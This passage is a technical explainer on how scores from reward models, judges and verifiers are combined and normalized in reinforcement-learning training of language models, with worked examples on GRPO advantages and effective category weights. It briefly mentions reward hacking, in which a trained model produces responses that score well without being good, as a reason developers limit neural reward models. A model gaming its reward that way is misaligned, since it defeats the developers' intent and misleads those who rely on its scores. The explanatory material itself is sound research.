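# Reward scale mismatch and normalization when several reward sources train one language model

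## How several reward sources train one language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text and then to imitate good answers to instructions. Most then add reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, something scores them, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Anything that scores responses is a reward source.

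General-purpose assistants usually need several reward sources because no single one suits every prompt. A program can check whether 17 × 24 equals 408, but not whether a condolence letter has the right tone. Scores from different sources have no common unit, and in a shared training run the source with the larger spread of scores can influence the model more than its designers intended, a problem called reward scale mismatch. Normalization means rescaling the scores, or quantities computed from them, to correct this mismatch.

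### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A reward model is a network trained on human or AI preferences to score a response with a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers attach a small output layer to a language model and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, so that the preferred response gets the higher score. The training rule (the Bradley-Terry model of paired choices) sets no upper or lower limit on the scores. One reward model might give a good response 4.2 and a poor one −1.3, while another trained on the same preferences might give them 0.9 and 0.2.

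A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade a response, often on a short bounded scale. For example, it might return a 7 when told to grade from 1 to 10. Some judges use a much coarser scale, such as those in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), which return only 0 or 1. Others produce intermediate values by grading several criteria separately. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a language model first turns each prompt into a fixed checklist of yes/no criteria, a trained grader marks each one, and the reward is the average of the marks. A response that meets two of three criteria scores 2/3, whereas a single pass/fail verdict would give it 0.

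A verifier checks a response against a known answer or rule and usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mathematics verifier in *Olmo 3* (2025) cleans up the format of the final answer and compares it with a reference answer using SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. Its code verifier runs the response against a set of test cases. A verifier can also be a model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, but model-based ones for science and mathematics. In its comparison over 450 training steps, the model-based verifiers did 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based mathematics checker. A model-based verifier is very similar to a judge with a reference answer, and papers differ in how they separate the two.

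Each kind of reward source has a weakness that keeps the others in use. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for mathematics and code because of reward hacking, in which the trained model finds responses that score well without being good. Rules are harder to exploit but apply to fewer tasks. In a controlled comparison, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on open-ended prompts with a reward model improved conversation and produced large gains in reasoning and coding, whereas training with verifiers improved reasoning but conversation lagged far behind.

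In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes a single reinforcement-learning stage that uses three reward sources across more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The team used rules to score tasks such as following a required format. For other queries, it prompted an earlier Qwen model to score the response against a reference answer. For queries with no reference answer, it used a reward model trained on human preferences.

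### One training step

At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the current model writes one or more responses to each. A reward source scores every response. The program converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than some baseline, and uses the advantages to adjust the model's parameters. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, each step used 32 questions with 16 responses apiece, so every update averaged over 512 scored responses.

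Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives that response. The direction of the update is the policy gradient ("policy" being the field's word for the model under training):

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

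$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the responses that the model samples for them. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes a response more probable. The advantage $A(x,y)$ multiplies this gradient, so a response with an advantage of 2 counts twice as much as one with an advantage of 1, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Apart from the KL penalty, discussed below, each reward source affects training only through the advantage.

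Raw scores would make poor multipliers. If all the responses to a prompt score between 7 and 9, an update on the raw scores pushes up the probability of every sampled response, the bad ones included, and only over a great many samples do the unwanted pushes cancel. Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ removes most of that noise. It does so without changing the average gradient, provided the baseline depends on the prompt and not on the response being scored. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so their total cannot change with the parameters:

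$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\, b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

### The KL penalty

A reward source is only a stand-in for what its designers want, and a model that drifts a long way from its starting point can end up with strange text that happens to score well. Many training runs therefore charge the model for drifting. The charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

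$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the trained model's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of points of reward needed to offset one unit of divergence. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the same objective for training with verifiers, where $r$ is 0 or 1.

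The coefficient on the KL penalty was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and 0.001 in the first stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced its reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training with verifiers has spread, and that many reasoning projects switch them off.

### Two ways to compute the advantage

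Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on human feedback, learns its baseline. A second network, the value network, predicts at each token of a response what the final return will be. The advantage of token $t$ is the gap between the return and that prediction:

$$A_t = R_t - V(x, y_{<t}), \qquad R_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{s \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}$$

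The return $R_t$ is the score of the whole response minus the KL penalties from token $t$ onwards. In Lambert's example, a response ends with a return of 0.73, and the value network's prediction rises from 0.45 near the beginning to 0.73 at the end. The early tokens get an advantage of 0.28 and the last one gets none, because the prediction then equals the return. Most implementations use a refinement called generalized advantage estimation, which combines prediction errors from several successive tokens.

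Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value network. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline. If their scores are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token of the response receives it. Take four responses to a mathematics problem, two correct and two wrong, with verifier scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO saves the memory that a value network would occupy, and it pays for this with more sampling: DeepSeek's researchers drew 64 responses per question in *DeepSeekMath*. They also moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into a separate term of the training loss, so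 that it never enters the advantage. Not everyone keeps the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts; the training objective in *Olmo 3* omits it.

PPO and GRPO share a safeguard against stale data. Sampling is slow, so developers often take several updates from one round of responses, and by the later updates the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. Both algorithms therefore weight each token by the ratio

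$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that did the sampling, and maximize

$$\min\big( \rho_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t \big)$$

with $A_i$ standing in for $A_t$ in GRPO. The clipping stops the update for a token once its probability has already moved more than a set proportion in the wanted direction. Short of that limit, both algorithms take an ordinary policy-gradient step, in proportion to the advantage.

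### Routing and summed rewards

None of these formulas requires that all scores come from the same place, and developers combine sources in two quite different ways. With routing, the category of the prompt decides which source scores its responses. If $k(x)$ is the source assigned to prompt $x$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{k(x)}(x,y)$$

With summed rewards, several sources score the same response and the program adds their scores, usually with weights $w_k$:

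$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

A difference in scale causes different problems depending on whether rewards are summed or each prompt is routed to a single source. Suppose a helpfulness model and a safety judge both score two responses to one prompt. The first response gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the second gets 2.5 and 1. With equal weights the totals are 4 and 3.5, so training favours the unsafe response only because the helpfulness scores cover a wider range. This cannot happen under routing, since only one source ranks the responses to each prompt. But a difference in scale can still give some prompts more influence than others, because all their gradients change the same parameters. Summed rewards therefore need a correction before they are added, while routing needs one that balances whole categories of prompts against each other.

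In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) argue against using one weighted sum of rewards for every prompt. They point out that a blend of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit safe requests but still produce risky responses to dangerous ones. Their system, built at Meta, separates prompts by task and gives each task its own reward model, judges that check whether responses meet certain constraints, and optimizer settings.

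Many pipelines both route prompts to different reward sources and sum several rewards, as *DeepSeek-R1* does in its second reinforcement-learning stage. Rule-based checks score reasoning prompts, while general prompts go to either a helpfulness or a safety reward model, depending on which dataset they belong to. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labeled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek then adds a reward for correct formatting and another for language consistency, equal to the fraction of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language. The published sum has no coefficients, so this fraction between 0 and 1 is added unweighted to both a rule-based correctness score on a mathematics prompt and a reward model's score on a request for advice. DeepSeek used the general prompts only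 in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training against the preference reward models could lead to reward hacking. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) similarly combines a specialized safety reward model with language checks that apply throughout training.

Developers can also keep the reward sources apart. According to *Where and What to Reward?*, training with verifiers and training with human-preference reward models usually run separately, each with its own data. Some recent recipes train a specialist model for each domain, then distill the specialists into one final model. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4, but adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about the method. Separation avoids the mismatch between domains, but a specialist can still have the problem if its own rewards come from several sources. *Reinforcement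 Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead trains on fully and partially verifiable tasks in the same GRPO loop, without separate stages.

Suppose a developer sends two kinds of prompt to different reward sources in one run, and puts equal numbers of each in every batch so that they count equally. One prompt asks for help with a cover letter, and a reward model scores its two sampled responses 6 and −2. The other asks how to make a nerve agent, and a safety judge scores a refusal 1 and a set of instructions 0. If the developer subtracts each pair's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages are ±4 for the cover letter and ±0.5 for the nerve agent. Each cover-letter response then has eight times the weight of a nerve-agent response in the update.

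## Why scores from different sources are not comparable

The reward model's scores of 6 and −2 for the cover letter cannot be converted to the same scale as the safety judge's 1 and 0 for the nerve agent. For reward models, this is because training determines which of two responses to a prompt scores higher and roughly by how much, but it does not set a zero point, and the gap between scores does not measure how important the difference is.

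### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each response a score $r$ and links the scores to the choices that annotators make between two responses to a prompt $x$:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big( r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) \big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that annotators prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust the network to minimize the loss

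$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big( r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) \big)$$

in the form given by Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. A pair adds 0.05 to the loss if the preferred response leads by three points, and 3.05 if it trails by three. The difference between the two scores is the margin, and the loss depends on nothing else.

### No common zero

Take any function $C(x)$ of the prompt and add it to every score:

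$$\big[r(x,y^+) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, conclude that preference data cannot identify the reward function. A reward model could add 50 points to every answer about cooking and subtract 20 from every answer about law, and it would fit its training data exactly as well, because the margins between compared answers, and so the loss, would stay the same. A 4 for a recipe and a 1 for a legal answer are therefore no evidence that the recipe is the better answer.

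Statisticians have long dealt with a milder version of this problem when scoring chess players. Adding one constant to every player's score doesn't change the predicted results, so an analyst has to impose a constraint. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero. One constraint is enough because chains of games connect the players. Preference data has no such chains between prompts, since annotators compare two recipes or two legal answers but never a recipe with a legal answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that comparing scores across domains "is not grounded" if all the comparisons in a dataset fall within domains.

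A real network scores every prompt with the same parameters, so it doesn't set a separate constant for each one, but it still ends up with offsets that the loss doesn't require. Some developers add a small penalty that pushes the two scores of each training pair towards opposite sides of zero, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) does. This sets the zero only by convention, so on a prompt where both training responses were poor, a score of zero marks a poor response.

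Offsets are the easier half of the problem, since a baseline computed for each prompt subtracts them. It does not touch the spread.

### What sets the spread

Doubling every score, unlike adding a constant, changes the loss. The data therefore do determine a scale, at least in principle. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first of two responses, and let $m$ be its margin over the second. The average loss on this pair is

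$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, or equivalently

$$m = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reward margin between two responses is the log-odds that annotators prefer one to the other. If 95% of annotators prefer a cover letter without a spelling mistake to one with it, the margin is 2.94. If 65% agree on which of two replies about a drug dose is safer, the margin is 0.62. A reward model that fits both sets of choices perfectly therefore gives the spelling mistake about 4.8 times the margin of the dose, but this ratio doesn't measure how important each choice is.

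Margins also grow where people would see little difference. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats a reference answer 99% of the time, a margin of 4.60, with one that beats it 99.9% of the time, a margin of 6.91. With a KL coefficient of 1, the gap of 2.31 makes the ideally trained model favour the second response by a further factor of ten, although a reader who already liked the reference would find the two about equally good.

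The scale of the scores also depends on who labels the data. Yan and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators about 64% of the time. If those rates held on every pair, the best-fitting margins between the two responses' scores would be 0.85 for human labels and 0.58 for AI labels. Switching from human to AI labels would then shrink the margins by about a third, even with the same prompts and responses.

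All this assumes a well-fitted model, and many reward models are not well fitted in this sense. When a dataset holds only one label for a pair, the observed agreement is 100% and the log-odds are infinite. The loss therefore always favors a wider margin $m$ for that pair. Its gradient has size $1 - \sigma(m)$, which is 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so a network large enough to memorize its training pairs can keep widening its scores for as long as training lasts. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) calls this a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models and adds a regularization term that penalizes extreme confidence, which provably keeps the best fit at a finite margin. Two models with identical labels can therefore differ in scale because one trained for longer or with weaker regularization.

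Reward scale can also become a practical problem as models grow. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes reward models of several sizes trained with the same procedure and dataset. The 2.6-billion-parameter model's raw scores varied so widely that the researchers squeezed them into the range from −4 to 4 before using them.

The usual test of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, cannot detect any of these differences. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) shows this for human raters, who also differ in where they start on a 0–100 scale and how much of it they use. Raj fitted a separate multiplier and offset to each of 1,394 raters. Pair accuracy stayed at 0.6834, as it must when every multiplier is positive, while the Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7%. Two reward models can likewise have the same accuracy even when one's scores are ten times as spread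 out as the other's.

### Judges and verifiers

Developers write a score range into a judge's prompt, but judges given the same range use it differently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several language models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The GPT-OSS judges spread their grades across the scale, while the Qwen3 judges put most of theirs near 10. Rewording the grading prompt changed the scale of the GPT-OSS grades but hardly affected the order of the solutions. In an extreme case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps, but all 15 of the grades that the study compared with other examiners' grades were either 3.5 or 7.5. The model's written justifications were nevertheless coherent legal analysis.

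Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured this clustering across 12 judge models. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had each judge grade every response individually, ten times. On the 1–10 scale, Qwen2.5 70B and the purpose-built judge Selene-1 gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Llama3 70B gave both responses the same grade in about 42% of comparisons on a 1–5 scale and 27% on a 1–10 scale. InternLM2.5 20B did so in 69% and 34%, respectively. The grades were also noisy, and even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent grade only 70–80% of the time.

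A finer scale reduces ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), moving from 9 possible grades to 99 sharply reduced ties for most methods of extracting a single grade, and averaging all the grades, weighted by the probabilities the judge assigned them, gave a continuous score. But changing the scale can also change the grades themselves, even after they are converted to a common range. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on thirteen numerical scales, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and converted the grades to a 0–100 range. On a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 10, and 88.3 with 0.3 to 0.7. Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of individual grades differed by more than 10 points from their value on the 0–5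 scale. Dividing a judge's grade by the top of its scale therefore doesn't recover the grade it would have given on another scale. The effect was larger on tasks that call for judgment than on those with checkable answers, which is a problem for training because judges mostly score tasks that call for judgment.

A verifier that returns 0 or 1 has no scale to use in its own way. Its spread depends only on the pass rate. If a share $q$ of responses passes, the standard deviation is

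$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

or 0.5 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. As the trained model masters a kind of problem, the spread of its rewards shrinks, although nobody has touched the verifier. Replacing the hard verdict with a language model's probability of answering "yes" makes the score continuous in principle, but Girrbach and colleagues found that most of these probabilities lay close to 0 or 1.

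The scores from reward models, judges and verifiers differ in the shape of their distributions as well as the width, and multiplying by a constant changes only the width. Suppose a reward model's scores follow a bell curve and a verifier passes one response in ten. If both are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top tenth of the reward model's scores starts at about 1.3, and very few scores exceed 3. Every response that passes the verifier gets exactly 3, and every failure gets −0.33. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compares several kinds of reward for mathematics by rescaling each source's scores using its own minimum and maximum. This matches the end points but doesn't change the shape of the distribution between them.

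*FLOORA* (2026), which trains a language model for architectural layouts, combines bounded rule-based rewards with an unbounded reward-model score that it rescales by a fixed constant. The paper cautions that this rescaling changes the strength of the preferences the trained model receives, and it tests several constants for that reason. A more systematic approach is to fit a separate multiplier, or temperature, to each source.

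### Measured score distributions

Yan and colleagues published figures for five reward models in 2024. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher.

| Base model | Parameters | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 8B | −14.7 | 15.6 | −0.03 | 4.53 | 78.9% |
| Baichuan2 | 13B | −13.1 | 10.6 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 86.8% |
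| Baichuan2 | 33B | −7.1 | 7.1 | 0.57 | 2.60 | 91.7% |
| Qwen2 | 72B | −10.1 | 16.6 | −0.98 | 3.13 | 93.4% |
| Baichuan2 | 177B | −6.7 | 14.2 | 6.70 | 2.84 | 95.0% |

The reward models' average scores range from about −1 to nearly 7, and the widest spread is 1.7 times the narrowest. The model with the widest spread is also the least accurate, so a wide spread doesn't indicate a good reward model. The table shows no consistent effect of model size, but the base models differ in too many other ways to isolate that effect.

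The researchers wanted to combine such models, along with grades from closed systems like GPT-4, in a scheme that they call heterologous reward fusion. To put the sources on one scale, they proposed scoring a common dataset with each of them. They chose HH-RLHF, a collection of about 170,000 human preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each source $k$, they computed the mean $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $s_k$ of its scores, to be applied during training as

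$$r_k'(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

Normalized with the figures in the table, a raw score of 7 from the 177B Baichuan2 model becomes 0.11, barely above average. The same 7 from the 33B model becomes 2.48, close to the highest score it gave. Yan and colleagues did not try the scheme in a full PPO run, which they considered too expensive, so they offer no evidence that it trains a better language model.

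Dividing by the standard deviation $s_k$ can shrink a reward model's score margins within each prompt even when those margins need no correction. The scores used to compute $s_k$ come from many prompts, so $s_k$ includes the differences between prompts, which contain the arbitrary offsets that preference training leaves undetermined. When these offsets are large, $s_k$ is large too, and dividing by it shrinks the margins.

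Even after standardization, scores from different reward models can still differ in how much they vary among responses to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments with five reward models trained on preferences labelled by an established reward model, ArmoRM. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the language model they would later help to train. The researchers standardized each of them, and ArmoRM itself, over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. Each model's total variance was then 1, but the variance within prompts was 0.63 for the reward model whose pairs all came from the language model, 0.31 for the one with no such pairs, and 0.26 for ArmoRM. The within-prompt standard deviation was 0.79 for the first model and 0.51 for ArmoRM.

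The spread also depends on which model writes the responses. ArmoRM's within-prompt variance was 0.26 on responses from a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, 0.24 on those from a 1-billion-parameter model, and 0.32 on those from the smaller model after fine-tuning on different data. A constant fitted to the responses in HH-RLHF may therefore be wrong for the model in training, and even one that fits at the start can become wrong as training changes the model's responses.

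## How score scale changes the weight of a prompt category

The arithmetic that gave a cover-letter response eight times the weight of a nerve-agent response also applies to whole categories of prompts. The resulting formula measures how much each category contributes to training, rather than how many prompts it contains.

### The effective category weight

Suppose a developer draws a share $p_k$ of the prompts from category $k$ and routes them to reward source $k$. Let $s_k$ be the source's typical within-prompt spread (the root mean square of its standard deviations on individual prompts). Each score is then $s_k$ times a score $u_k$ on a unit scale, and subtracting the prompt's mean score leaves the advantage

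$$A(x,y) = s_k\,\big[\,u_k(x,y) - \bar u_k(x)\,\big]$$

Putting this into the policy gradient and grouping the prompts by category gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_k p_k\, s_k\, g_k, \qquad g_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \in k,\; y}\big[\,(u_k - \bar u_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient that the category would produce if its source had unit scale. The share and the spread appear only as a product, so doubling a source's scores changes the average update exactly as doubling its number of prompts would. The effective category weight is this product as a fraction of the total:

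$$w_k = \frac{p_k\, s_k}{\sum_j p_j\, s_j}$$

A run might send half its prompts to a helpfulness reward model with a within-prompt spread of 2.0 and the other half to a safety judge with a spread of 0.25.

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 50% | 50% |
| Within-prompt spread | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Share × spread | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| Effective weight | 89% | 11% |

The ratio is 8 to 1, so a 50/50 mix trains the model like an 89/11 mix of sources with equal scales. An ordinary safety judge can produce this effect. If it returns only 0 or 1 and 93% of responses pass, its scores have a spread of 0.25.

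The developer can restore the balance by multiplying the safety scores by eight, by making safety prompts eight-ninths of the batch, or by whitening each source's scores separately. Larger scores and extra prompts have the same effect only on average. Multiplying the scores requires no extra sampling, but it increases both the signal and the noise in the safety gradient by a factor of eight. With eight times as many safety prompts, the signal also grows by a factor of eight, but the noise grows only by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, because the random errors from different prompts partly cancel.

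In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect in terms of the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. A task with larger gradients trains as if its learning rate were higher. Developers then have to lower the rate for the whole run to keep that task stable, which leaves the other tasks undertrained.

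### What the spread leaves out

If a developer multiplies one source's scores by a constant, the formula is exact. Comparing two different sources takes an extra assumption, since the weights $w_k$ are true shares of the update only if the unit-scale gradients $g_k$ are about equally large. A theorem in *RAGEN-2* (2026) limits how large the gradient for one prompt can be, where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt:

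$$\|\nabla_\theta J(x)\| \;\le\; \sigma(x)\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_y \|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

A small spread in scores therefore guarantees a weak gradient. A large spread can also produce a weak gradient if the scores are mostly noise, because the gradient contributions from different responses then cancel. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) extend a similar bound to whole tasks and derive the category formula by assuming that log-probability gradients vary little in size compared with the rewards. That assumption can fail badly. Wu and colleagues found squared gradients up to 33 times larger on one task than on others, even after GRPO had normalized the advantages.

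For scores of 0 and 1 it is possible to be more precise. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that the update for a prompt with pass rate $q$, with only the mean subtracted, is proportional to

$$q(1-q)\,\big(\bar\nabla_1 - \bar\nabla_0\big)$$

where $\bar\nabla_1$ and $\bar\nabla_0$ are the average log-probability gradients of the passing and failing responses. Suppose the difference between these averages keeps its size while training raises the safety judge's pass rate from 93% to 99%. The spread falls from 0.25 to 0.10, which would cut the safety category's effective weight from 11% to about 5%. But the gradient itself falls faster, by a factor of about six rather than 2.5. The helpfulness model's scores have no ceiling and need not shrink in the same way, so the balance can keep moving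 towards helpfulness during a run in which nobody changes a setting. Some of this is reasonable, since a model that rarely fails has less to learn, though on dangerous prompts the rare failures are the ones that matter.

### A shared range is not a shared scale

Some developers keep every reward between 0 and 1. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), which chooses training prompts by how much the model can learn from them, recommends this whenever reward magnitudes differ across prompts, tasks or datasets. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses two rewards at different stages of training and bounds both, so that its developers don't have to retune the KL coefficient and GRPO's clipping range for each stage.

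Putting scores on a common range from 0 to 1 limits the mismatch, because their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. Standard deviations can still differ below that limit. For example, those of verifiers with pass rates of 50% and 99% differ by a factor of five. *SCOPE-RL* points out that a prompt whose responses all receive the same reward contributes no gradient, whatever the range.

Lv and colleagues measured the imbalance in a training set of nine tasks, each with its own metric. The metrics include exact match, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and ranking quality, all of which run from 0 to 1. They had the model answer the prompts once and computed the average absolute advantage for each task. The standard deviation of these averages across tasks was 54% of their mean when only the mean reward was subtracted, and 34% when GRPO also divided by each prompt's standard deviation.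 These measurements were taken before any training, so they show that the mismatch exists but not that it makes the trained model worse.

Graded metrics such as F1 don't always have higher variance than pass/fail ones, although the paper also predicts that they will dominate for that reason. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of $m$ have a variance of at most $m(1-m)$, and pass/fail scores always reach that maximum. A graded metric can therefore have higher variance only if its mean is closer to 0.5 than the pass rate is, as when the pass/fail task is very easy or very hard.

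### Offsets add noise, not weight

An offset doesn't appear in the formula for the effective weight because it drops out of the expected gradient. But that expectation covers every response the model could write, and a training step uses only a few of them.

A separate baseline for each prompt removes the offset, but a single baseline for the whole batch does not. Suppose a batch has equal numbers of helpfulness and safety scores, averaging 4.93 and 0.93, so the batch average is 2.93. A safe response with a score of 1 then gets an advantage of −1.93, and an unsafe one with a score of 0 gets −2.93. The update makes every sampled safety response less probable, including the safe ones. The unsafe ones fall further, so the net effect is correct over enough samples, but the useful signal is a one-point difference between two large negative numbers.

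To see how much noise this adds, let $d$ be the distance between a prompt's mean score and the baseline. If the size of the log-probability gradient doesn't depend on the score, the noise variance from each response is roughly proportional to

$$\sigma^2 + d^2$$

For the safety prompts, this is $0.25^2 + 2^2 = 4.06$, compared with 0.0625 when the baseline is the prompt's own mean. The shared baseline multiplies the noise variance by 65, so the developer would need about 65 times as many safety responses to get an equally precise gradient. For the helpfulness prompts, the variance only doubles, from 4 to 8. An offset of a given size therefore increases the noise variance by the largest factor for the source with the smallest spread.

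PPO's value network predicts a baseline for each prompt, and an accurate baseline removes the offset. But value networks are usually trained to minimize squared error. If the errors are proportional to the scale of the scores, helpfulness prompts count 64 times as much as safety prompts in the loss, and predictions for safety prompts may improve slowly. The same problem arose earlier in training game-playing agents. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how Hessel and colleagues in 2018 used a method called PopArt to normalize each task's rewards, so that a task's influence on the update no longer depended on its reward scale. PopArt significantly improved agents that learned many tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments.

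### Scale as a change in the KL price

In runs with a KL penalty, scale has a further effect, because the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is a price in points of reward. To see what the price does, hold the prompt fixed and find the response probabilities that maximize the average score minus the penalty. Setting the derivative for each response to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives

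$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

The solution, which *EXACT* (2026) derives in full, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal model is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score. An offset multiplies all the exponentials for a prompt by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ then divides out. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves that offsets also have no effect on the optimum under a wider family of penalties.

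Multiplying the scores by $c$ changes the exponential factor in the optimal policy to $\exp(cr/\beta)$, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. The helpfulness prompts in the example have eight times the spread of the safety prompts, so their KL penalty is one eighth as strong per unit of spread. At $\beta = 1$, if one helpfulness response scores one spread above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e^{2}$, or 7.4. For safety responses with the same relative lead, the factor is $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28.

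Suppose 6.7% of the starting model's responses to the safety prompts are unsafe, which is the failure rate behind the spread of 0.25. A safe response scores one point more than an unsafe one, so with $\beta = 1$ the ideal model's odds of giving a safe response are $e$ times the starting model's, and 2.6% of its responses are unsafe. If the developer multiplies the judge's scores by eight, the odds become $e^8$ times the starting model's, and about one response in 40,000 is unsafe.

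Here prompt shares and score scale stop being interchangeable. The full objective is

$$\sum_k p_k \big( \mathbb{E}[\,r_k\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL},k} \big)$$

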